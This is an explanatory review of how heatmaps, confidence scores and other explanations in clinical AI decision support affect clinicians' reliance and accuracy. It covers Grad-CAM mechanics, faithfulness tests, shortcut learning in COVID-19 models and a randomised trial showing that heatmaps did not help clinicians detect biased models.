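# Explanations and uncertainty displays in clinical AI decision support

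## What do clinical AI tools show besides their answer, and how is their effect measured?

Clinical AI decision support is software that uses a model trained on past cases to give a doctor or nurse advice about a new patient, in the form of a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation. Many tools add an explanation, which is anything on the screen meant to tell the clinician why the tool gave that advice, and many add a number for how certain the advice is. Developers hope these extras will help clinicians accept correct advice more often and catch more of the tool's mistakes. Results so far are mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI advice. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement,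 six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained advice.

Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, tested a commercial tool that searches chest radiographs for nodules, infiltration (hazy patches that can mean pneumonia) and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). If the tool detects an infiltration with a score of 80%, the radiologist sees the finding, the percentage and a patch of colour over that part of the lung. In this product the colour repeats the score, with red for high and blue for low. At the maker's default setting the tool displays nothing below 15%, so an unmarked radiograph can still have a low score.

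### The kinds of display

The patch of colour is a heatmap. In most research, the colours mark the parts of the image that most affected the output. Software identifies these parts from the model's internal calculations, or by hiding parts of the image and recording how the output changes. Some tools draw a box or an outline instead. These displays are the most common kind in imaging research. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) collected 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. Of these, 37 used a method that scores image regions or other inputs by importance, and 11 used example cases.

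In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) designed three further displays for a mock tool that diagnoses strep throat, a bacterial infection, from a smartphone photograph. The first was a feature attribution, a bar chart in which the direction of each bar showed whether redness, pus, enlarged tonsils or "strawberry tongue" pushed the prediction towards strep or away from it. The second showed the patient's photograph beside two similar throats with the same diagnosis as the prediction and two throats with the opposite diagnosis. The third gave the tool's overall sensitivity (the share of infected patients it detects) and specificity (the share of uninfected patients it clears) next to the same figures for the rapid strep test.

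The bars and the example throats are local explanations because they concern one patient's result. The performance figures were the same on every screen, and Jackson and colleagues class such information as a global explanation, meaning one about the model as a whole. Language models have added another kind of explanation, the written rationale, which argues for a diagnosis from the patient's findings in a few sentences or paragraphs.

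Unlike an explanation, a confidence score of "80%" doesn't show a clinician why the tool gave its answer. It also may not mean that 80 in 100 such patients have the condition. Hong and colleagues warn that the score on their chest-radiograph tool does not properly reflect the probability that an abnormality is present, and they recommend that readers also look at low-scoring marks.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

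Clinicians over-rely on a tool when they follow its wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject its right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the skill of telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

Hong and colleagues found considerable under-reliance when five trainee radiologists read 249 chest radiographs with an AI tool's marks displayed. The tool alone correctly identified 84.6% of the radiographs with a significant abnormality, while the trainees identified between 68.2% and 71.5%, depending on whether they saw an outline, a heatmap or both. The trainees had evidently rejected many of the tool's correct detections, but also many of its false alarms, since their specificity was about 89%, compared with 70.1% for the tool. These differences largely offset each other in overall accuracy, which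 was 77.8% for the tool and 75.2% to 77.0% for the trainees, with no significant difference between them.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms as an example of over-reliance. Clinicians accepted a mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

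Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error: following a wrong instruction (an error of commission) and missing a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission), as when a radiologist passes over a nodule that the software left unmarked. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a related state, complacency, in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable, they have several tasks to do and their shift is nearly over.

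Over-reliance is an outcome that researchers can count, and it is easily confused with automation bias, which is one of its possible causes. A clinician may also check wrong advice carefully and still follow it because the case is hard.

Trust is a poor substitute for either. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, and Raees and Papangelis note that people can give a high rating to a system that merely tends to agree with them. Questionnaire results are nonetheless more common. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, of which 28 reported higher self-reported trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, and 11 reported a favourable change in what clinicians did.

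### What a single accuracy figure hides

Let p be the tool's own accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is right. The accuracy of clinician and tool together is then

team accuracy = p × (accuracy when the advice is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the advice is wrong)

The last term reflects how well clinicians catch the tool's errors. If the tool is right nine times in ten, that term has a weight of only one tenth, so clinicians could become much worse at spotting mistakes while the total barely changed.

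In an invented example, clinicians who see no explanations decide correctly in 85% of cases when the tool's advice is right and 40% when it is wrong. With explanations, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the explanations have made clinicians more willing to follow the tool's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when advice is right | 85% | 90% |
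| Accuracy when advice is wrong | 40% | 30% |
| Team accuracy if p = 0.9 | 80.5% | 84% |
| Team accuracy if p = 0.6 | 67% | 66% |

The same explanations, with the same effect on the same clinicians, look helpful with the better tool and slightly harmful with the worse one. Explanations raise clinicians' accuracy by 5 points when the advice is right and lower it by 10 points when the advice is wrong. If p is the share of cases with right advice, they break even where 5p = 10(1 − p), which is at p = 2/3. Even above that point, clinicians make more errors on the cases with wrong advice. In 1,000 cases at p = 0.9, the team makes 35 more correct decisions with explanations, but clinicians decide correctly for only 30 of the 100 patients with wrong advice, compared with 40 without explanations.

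In an experiment, researchers often set p through their choice of cases. A total from a study in which half the advice was wrong is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a tool that errs one time in twenty. If the researchers publish both conditional accuracies, a reader can recalculate the total for a different p, though with some caution, because the accuracies may themselves change with p. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, so clinicians using a more accurate tool may be less able to notice when it fails.

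How often people follow a tool's advice doesn't determine how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a tool that is right in 66.7% of cases and users who follow it in 66.7% of cases. Their final decisions are 100% accurate if they override only the wrong advice, but 33.3% accurate if they override only correct advice.

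*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice with and without written explanations, reports a result close to the invented example. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper cautions against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

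### Study designs

Measuring how advice affected a decision usually requires knowing what the clinician thought beforehand. Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects pneumonia, the tool also suggests pneumonia, and the doctor's final answer is pneumonia. The older method, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, counts this as over-reliance, although the advice may have changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a newer method that excludes every case in which the first judgement and the advice agree. It then measures how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice, and how often people who started out wrong switched to right advice.

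*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* shows how a reader study can collect this information. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a set of images with and without a tool. Here, six intensive-care doctors each recorded an unaided answer for a radiograph, then saw the heatmap and recorded a final answer. The researchers used CT scans to determine the correct answers. They included a higher proportion of pneumothorax cases than the wider collection contained, which is a sensible way to get enough positive cases but makes the readers' task unlike an ordinary shift. Asking for an unaided answer first also changes the situation under study, because clinicians get a second look at the image and commit to an opinion before seeing the advice. Jackson and colleagues mention one study in which clinicians performed better when the advice came first.

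A vignette study replaces the image set with written or illustrated patient cases, often in an online survey. It is cheap, reaches far more clinicians, and lets researchers choose which cases include wrong advice. However, it measures only choices on a form, with no patient waiting and no consequences. The AI may also be simulated, as it was in 12 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, where the researchers controlled its output.

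Trials in live care can show whether busy clinicians look at the display and whether patients receive different treatment. They are weaker than the other designs for studying how clinicians respond to wrong advice, because researchers cannot ethically plant it in a real patient's record. They must wait for natural errors, which are rare if the tool is good, and the correct diagnosis may emerge weeks later or never. Only 2 of Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. Ud Din and colleagues describe one deployment in a working emergency department, where physicians saw AI predictions with heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

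Any study of explanations needs three conditions: clinicians with no AI, clinicians with AI advice alone, and clinicians with the advice plus the explanation. In one experiment that had all three, summarised by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The last increase was not statistically significant. Without the advice-only condition, the study would have appeared to show a gain of six points from explainable AI. Ud Din and colleagues make this mistake in their tally of effects on decision-making, which lists the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results for explanations.

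Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring the tool by itself as well. That measurement supplies p.

### The strep-throat study

Gomez and colleagues tested their three displays in a vignette study with 121 telehealth providers (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants). Each provider judged eight cases from a short description and a throat photograph. They had the modified Centor score, a standard checklist of age and symptoms, for the first four cases, and the AI's answer with one randomly assigned display for the other four. Sensitivity rose from 10% with the Centor score to about 60% with the AI under every display. Specificity was 75% with the Centor score. With the AI, it was 90% when the display showed similar cases, 77% when it showed performance figures and 65% when it showed the bar chart.

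The AI's verdict was correct in all four of the study's cases. In the formula, p was 1 and the second term vanished, so a provider who copied the AI's answers without looking at the photographs would have scored 100%. The study can therefore measure under-reliance but not over-reliance. Under-reliance was common. Providers who saw the bar chart agreed with the AI in only 63% of cases, compared with 76% for those who saw similar cases. The similar cases may have helped providers see that the AI was right. They may equally have made any verdict more persuasive, in which case the same display would have done harm when the AI was wrong. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for tests that include AI errors, and a later systematic review, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, marks the study down for it.

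Other features of the study also make it hard to attribute the large rise in sensitivity to explanations. No group saw the AI's result without a display, and no group worked unaided. Providers always saw the Centor cases first, and these were different from the AI cases. The AI labelled each case "positive" or "negative", while the Centor screen gave infected patients a likelihood of 11–17%, which a reasonable clinician might well read as negative. Each provider saw only two infected patients per tool.

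The study clearly shows that providers' trust in a tool may not match how they act on it. Providers agreed with the AI far more often than with the Centor score, yet those who saw the bar chart or the performance figures rated the AI as less trustworthy. They also sent more uninfected patients for a confirmatory test (51% and 45%, compared with 30% with the Centor score).

Few studies measure how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, of which 13 separated their results by whether the advice was right or wrong, and 2 measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 imaging studies, of which 6 explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept a wrong prediction. Two found a benefit, both with displays that the researchers had designed for that purpose. Two found harm, one found no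 effect, and one had mixed results.

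## How is a heatmap made, and does it show what the model relied on?

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) described what has become a standard way to make a heatmap. They designed it for convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer contains filters that respond to particular patterns, such as edges in the early layers and larger structures in the late ones. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. The network uses the last set of feature maps to calculate a score for each possible diagnosis.

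### Grad-CAM step by step

Suppose the network gives a high score for pneumothorax. The software goes back to the last set of feature maps, which contain the most complex patterns and still preserve their positions. For every cell of every map it calculates a gradient, meaning how much the pneumothorax score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients within each map, so that each map has a single weight:

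αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the pneumothorax score before the network converts its scores to probabilities, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of cells in the map. The software multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Finally, the method enlarges the grid L to the size of the image, filling in smoothly between the cells, and colours it. Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative totals because those positions probably belong to another class. Without this step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the target object.

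An invented network with only two feature maps, each 2 × 2, is enough to show the arithmetic.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, value | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Map 1, gradient | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Map 2, value | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Map 2, gradient | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Weighted sum | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Heatmap | 2.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

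The gradients average 0.5 for map 1 and −0.4 for map 2, so the weighted sum in the top left cell is 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 × 0 = 2.0. The finished heatmap is bright at the top left, faint at the bottom left and blank on the right.

The blank half is misleading because the network detected a pattern there that lowered the pneumothorax score, but to the clinician it looks the same as a region that had no effect. The averaging step also discards information. In map 1, the score was four times as sensitive to the top left cell as to the top right, but both cells get the same weight of 0.5.

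Grad-CAM maps are coarse because the network's last feature maps are small. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, these feature maps were 14 × 14 cells. If the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, which is 2.5 cm across on a radiograph showing a 35 cm width of the body. A small nodule can fit inside one cell. The contours look smooth on the screen because the map is enlarged to match the image, which adds no detail.

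Vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches, can have the same limit. *Parameter-Efficient LoRA-GRL Adaptation for Cross-Center Classification of Benign and Malignant Lung Nodules* adapts Grad-CAM to a transformer with 196 patches, which again gives a 14 × 14 grid. The researchers had to take gradients from the second-to-last block because the patches in the last block receive none. They present the maps as a qualitative aid and do not claim that the maps locate nodules accurately.

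### Faithfulness and localisation

A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and it localises well if it marks the disease. It can do one without the other. For example, doctors often treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with a chest drain, so a model may learn to identify the condition by recognising the drain. A faithful heatmap would then mark the drain. If the heatmap marked the collapsed lung instead, it would look more convincing but misrepresent what the model relied on.

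The opposite error, in which a heatmap overlaps a lesion without reflecting the model's evidence, is harder to notice. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points out that this can happen because of the structure of the image or the way software prepared it. Clinicians can judge whether the colour lies on a lesion, but nothing on the screen lets them check whether it reflects what the model relied on.

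### Tests of faithfulness

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a minimum test for heatmaps. The researchers took networks trained on everyday images and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. A fully randomised network retains nothing from training, so if its heatmaps look like those of the trained network, they cannot show what the trained network learned.

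Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps, which colour each pixel by its effect on the score, passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back to the pixels, produced almost the same picture however many layers the researchers randomised. The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

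*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether guided backpropagation passes a sanity check depends on the task. The researchers made images containing more than one object and trained a model to label only one of them. On this task guided backpropagation passed, because it highlighted the object that determined the label and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

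Arun, Gaw and colleagues repeated the randomisation test on chest radiographs with eight heatmap methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). A method passed if its maps from the randomised network differed from the originals at least as much as the maps of two different radiographs usually differ from each other. Five methods failed on a pneumothorax dataset and two on a pneumonia dataset. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both.

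Passing the test is weak evidence that a heatmap shows what the model relied on. It shows that the map depends on the trained weights, but such a map could still mark the wrong regions.

Arun and colleagues also trained two networks of the same design on the same radiographs and compared their heatmaps, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical. On the pneumothorax images, the most consistent heatmap method scored 0.643 and the least consistent 0.176. Two networks trained specifically to outline pneumothorax scored 0.976. Retraining a model could therefore change the heatmap for a patient whose diagnosis stays the same. The maps may still be faithful despite their low similarity, because two models may reach the same diagnosis from different evidence.

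### Tests of localisation

Arun and colleagues measured localisation by comparing each heatmap, pixel by pixel, with outlines or boxes marking the disease. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 when a map marks all the diseased pixels and no others. For comparison, they also scored a network trained to locate the disease and a fixed template made by averaging the marked regions of earlier patients.

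| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Fixed template, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, located disease significantly better than the template, a picture that ignored the patient's radiograph. The other seven methods, including Grad-CAM, were not significantly better than the template. But XRAI failed the randomisation test on both datasets, so a developer who chose a method by localisation alone would have picked one whose maps may not show what the model relied on. Arun and colleagues recommend a purpose-built detection network when clinicians need to know where the disease is.

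Under these scores, a faithful map counts as a failure if the model used something outside the outline. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this and give the chest tube as an example.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared how well heatmaps and radiologists located findings on chest radiographs. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to set the standard, and three others outlined them independently. The researchers scored the second group's outlines and the heatmaps against that standard. They used only radiographs on which the model had detected the finding correctly, so its missed diagnoses did not count against the heatmaps.

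Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but according to the preprint, its overlap with the standard was still 26.6% worse than the radiologists' on average. On an easier measure, whether the hottest point of the map fell inside the outline, Grad-CAM was 29.4% worse. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, and tended to grow when findings were small, numerous or irregular in shape. Grad-CAM overlapped with the standard more than the radiologists did on two findings, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), but it did not outperform them on these when only the hottest point counted.

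The model detected tubes, wires and other support devices almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the heatmap's hottest point lay on a device in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues could not determine whether such misses came from the model or from the heatmap method. They also found that Grad-CAM localised better when the model was more confident, which suggests the map is least accurate on the uncertain cases where a clinician would most want help.

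Three-dimensional scans may be even harder to map accurately. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional network. Of these, 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. The paper's own transformer gave better maps, but the ratings came from one radiologist in a study by the method's developers.

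### Newer models

Transformers calculate attention weights, which control how much each image patch draws on every other patch, and researchers often display these weights as heatmaps. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey, cites a study in which attention maps traced pneumothorax better than Grad-CAM and physicians rated them more highly. These results concern localisation and physicians' preferences, not whether the heatmaps show what the model relied on, which is called faithfulness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes earlier findings on faithfulness in medical transformers as inconsistent across tasks and network designs.

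*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps from vision-language models, which process images together with text, against three criteria. The heatmap had to overlap the marked abnormality more than it overlapped shifted or randomly placed boxes. It had to agree with radiologists' outlines. The highlighted regions also had to affect the model's output, which the researchers checked by covering each of 256 patches in turn and rerunning the model. Every medical vision-language model failed at least one criterion, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest radiographs met all three. Heatmaps from this older kind of model may therefore be more dependable, though the first criterion is a much lower bar than matching a radiologist.

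### Shortcut learning

A faithful heatmap can reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the disease in its training data but has no medical connection with it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied this in models built the way many groups built them early in the pandemic. The training set combined 408 COVID-19 radiographs, many of them cropped from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 radiographs from one American hospital, used as negative cases. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell positive cases from negative ones.

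The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from Spanish hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

The researchers made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a gradient-based method. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted arrows, image borders, the patient's shoulders or the letters that technicians place on a radiograph to mark left and right. The researchers also trained a separate network to turn negative radiographs into positive-looking ones and vice versa. The network changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed the letters too.

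DeGrave and colleagues showed by editing radiographs that the model relied on left-right markers and shoulder position. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image (13.85 in log-odds) and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 radiographs, multiplied the odds by about 700.

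Testing at another hospital would not catch every shortcut. The models could also recognise a patient's sex, and if infection rates differed between men and women at both hospitals, that cue would still help the models predict infection. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their study makes a good case for heatmaps as a tool for developers, who can compare many images and then test a suspicion by experiment. DeGrave thought it unlikely that hospitals had adopted such models widely, according to the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021).

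### Where, but not what

Many of the COVID-19 shortcuts were visible because they lay outside the lungs, but other shortcuts are spread across the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 radiographs, differed in overall sharpness and contrast. A model that relied on the sharpness of the lung region could produce a heatmap centred on the lungs, and it would look as if the model had relied on signs of disease there.

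Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only where the model found its evidence. Colour over the lower left lung could mean that the model responded to consolidation, a drain, an electrode on the skin or the grain of the image. A radiologist who sees that colour next to the word "pneumonia" will probably assume it was consolidation, because a colleague pointing to the same spot would mean that.

The limits of a heatmap matter most when the model's advice is wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues list among the benefits of Grad-CAM that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations", which helps an engineer trying to understand a failure. But a plausible location can make it harder for a clinician to reject a mistaken diagnosis. A doctor reading one patient's radiograph has no practical way to alter the image and run the model again, which is how one finds out what the model responded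 to within the coloured area.

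## Can clinicians tell from a heatmap that a model is biased?

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians can tell from a heatmap that a model is biased, in a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. They built models that relied on features unrelated to the disease, showed the models' advice to 457 clinicians, and gave about half of them heatmaps that exposed the flaw. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, they expected biased advice to lower diagnostic accuracy and heatmaps to recover part of the loss. Regulators had similar hopes for explanations.

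### How the trial worked

The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They completed an online survey of nine vignettes, each about a patient with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Every vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph.

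Participants judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have more than one of these, so participants made three separate diagnoses for each vignette. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A wrong diagnosis can therefore lead to an unnecessary drug or leave a patient untreated.

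According to The Hospitalist, the survey began with two vignettes without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. Six vignettes with AI advice followed, and a ninth included a consultation from a hypothetical colleague, for comparison with human advice. Three of the AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one, and participants didn't know which was which. The AI scored the likelihood of each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Of the participants, 226 were randomly assigned to see heatmaps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone. The heatmaps were made with Grad-CAM and appeared only for diagnoses that scored above 50.

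The comparison between people with and without heatmaps is the most dependable in the trial, because random assignment should have made the two groups otherwise alike. The baseline vignettes always came first and the colleague's always came last, so practice or fatigue could affect any comparison with them.

### Three biased models

The researchers trained the biased pneumonia model to predict patients' age and presented it as a predictor of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. It gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over. A second model gave a high heart-failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had run the radiograph through a software filter, which had nothing to do with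 the patient's lungs.

Each participant saw only one of these biases, in three vignettes. The standard model scored the other two diagnoses in those vignettes, so a participant given the age model could see a sensible heart-failure score beside a worthless pneumonia score.

The three models simulate shortcut learning. Age and weight are related to many illnesses, so a real model could learn to rely on them too heavily. The filter resembles the differences between image sources that the COVID-19 models used as a shortcut.

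Because the biased scores were always high, every biased prediction in the heatmap group came with a map. The University of Michigan published an example from the age model in which the patient did not have pneumonia and the colour lay over the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where bone density changes with age. In an example from the standard model, the colour covered one lung. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the biased maps obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

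### Results

Accuracy in the trial means the share of diagnoses that participants got right. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the totals for each condition.

| AI advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, score only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, score and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
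| Biased model, score only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, score and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, heatmaps added 1.5 points to the gain from AI advice. The two intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be due to chance.

With the biased model, participants who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. (The rounded figures in the table differ by 2.2.) The interval is consistent with heatmaps having no effect, recovering nearly two-thirds of the 11.3 points lost, or deepening the loss by 2.7 points.

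The heatmaps are unlikely to have fully restored participants' accuracy, which would have required a gain of about 11 points, well outside the interval. In the comparison with baseline, even the favourable end of the interval leaves participants with heatmaps 4.9 points below their unaided accuracy.

Without heatmaps, most of the loss was in specificity, as expected from advice that always overstated the disease, and the heatmaps did little to correct it. The bias may also have harmed accuracy on the affected diagnosis more than the table shows. The registration defines accuracy over all three diagnoses in a vignette, but only one had a biased score. If the published figures follow that definition, they understate the effect on that diagnosis because they include two for which the advice was normal.

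A tool with this kind of bias could still look useful in an overall evaluation. Suppose it affects clinicians' accuracy as the standard model did for most patients and as the biased model did for the rest. Based on the trial's estimates without heatmaps, the gains and losses cancel out when the second group makes up about 20% of patients. If that group makes up 10%, average accuracy rises by about 1.5 points, even though accuracy for the group falls by 11.3 points. In *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, the editorial that accompanied the trial, Khera, Simon and Ross (2023) warn that automation bias may benefit patients where the model performs well and harm them where it is inaccurate (quoted in AuntMinnie).

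In *JAMA research*, Miliard quotes the researchers' conclusion that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models." The registered outcomes cover the accuracy of diagnoses and treatments, but not whether participants noticed the bias. Some may have seen that the heatmap highlighted an odd area and followed the score anyway.

### Why the heatmaps failed

Many participants probably had no reason to look for bias. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% did not know AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used a decision support tool before. They were also clinicians who make treatment decisions, and The Hospitalist notes that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better. Clinicians have to know what a heatmap represents to recognize an odd one as a warning. Jabbour similarly told the University of Michigan that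 clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

Clinicians also can't identify the bias from a single heatmap. A clinician who saw colour over the bones would have to notice that the patients with high scores were all over 80, and that younger patients with similar lungs had lower scores, to work out that the model was estimating age. Three vignettes are too few to reveal that pattern. The filter would be even harder to identify, because it can change the whole image and there may be no meaningful location to highlight.

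But participants could reject the advice without identifying the bias, as long as they saw that the model's evidence was not in the lungs. Even this may be difficult on a chest radiograph, which flattens the whole depth of the chest into one image. The ribs overlap the lungs, so a clinician can mistake colour marking a rib for colour marking the lung behind it. If the patient is 85, breathless and feverish, pneumonia is already a reasonable suspicion, and the model's high score seems to confirm it.

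A clinician who does notice that a heatmap highlights the wrong area could also blame the heatmap rather than the model. The clinician may well be right, since the heatmaps that Saporta and colleagues tested often missed tubes and wires. Clinicians who learn from experience that heatmaps are unreliable may sensibly ignore them, and then miss the cases where a strange map reveals a real fault in the model. The trial can't show which of these explanations is right.

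The Michigan group had earlier been more hopeful. *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021) described a model for the same three diagnoses that focused on pacemakers when it predicted heart failure, and suggested that clinicians might recognise such a shortcut and discount the output. A shortcut based on a pacemaker is probably harder to recognise than one based on a collarbone, because a pacemaker is a real sign of heart trouble. Heatmap colour over it would look reasonable even if the patient's current breathing problem had another cause.

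### Objections to the trial

The bias was deliberately extreme. Few real models would give a high pneumonia score to every patient over 80, so the fall of 11.3 points is not an estimate of the harm from any product on sale. But such an extreme bias should have been easier to spot in a heatmap. Since highlighting the skeleton did not correct clinicians' decisions, highlighting a subtler feature such as a pacemaker seems unlikely to.

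Participants also saw AI advice in only six cases, and it was biased in three of them. A hospital tool might perform well for months before it failed, so complacency could make over-reliance worse in practice. But longer use would also give clinicians more chances to notice a pattern and discuss it with colleagues.

Participants may have been less careful than they would be in practice because nothing was at stake, a usual weakness of vignette studies. But Khera and colleagues point out that clinicians on a busy ward have less time to question the AI, which could make them less careful than the participants were. It is hard to know which matters more. The participants were also younger than average for the profession, with a median age of 34.

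The clinicians' lack of training in reading heatmaps is a more serious limitation. Suman Pal, a hospital physician at the University of New Mexico who had no part in the trial, told The Hospitalist that researchers need to study how clinicians can learn to identify the usefulness and limitations of AI. The trial is good evidence about how clinicians interpret heatmaps without training, but much weaker evidence about how they would interpret them after practising on examples of known failures.

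### Other experiments with wrong or biased advice

The same research group again found that wrong advice harms clinicians' decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 259 clinicians about patients with acute respiratory failure and the same three possible diagnoses. This time the researchers selected the model's ordinary errors instead of building in a bias, and mixed in some correct predictions (about 11% of the total). Clinicians made the correct treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with these predictions.

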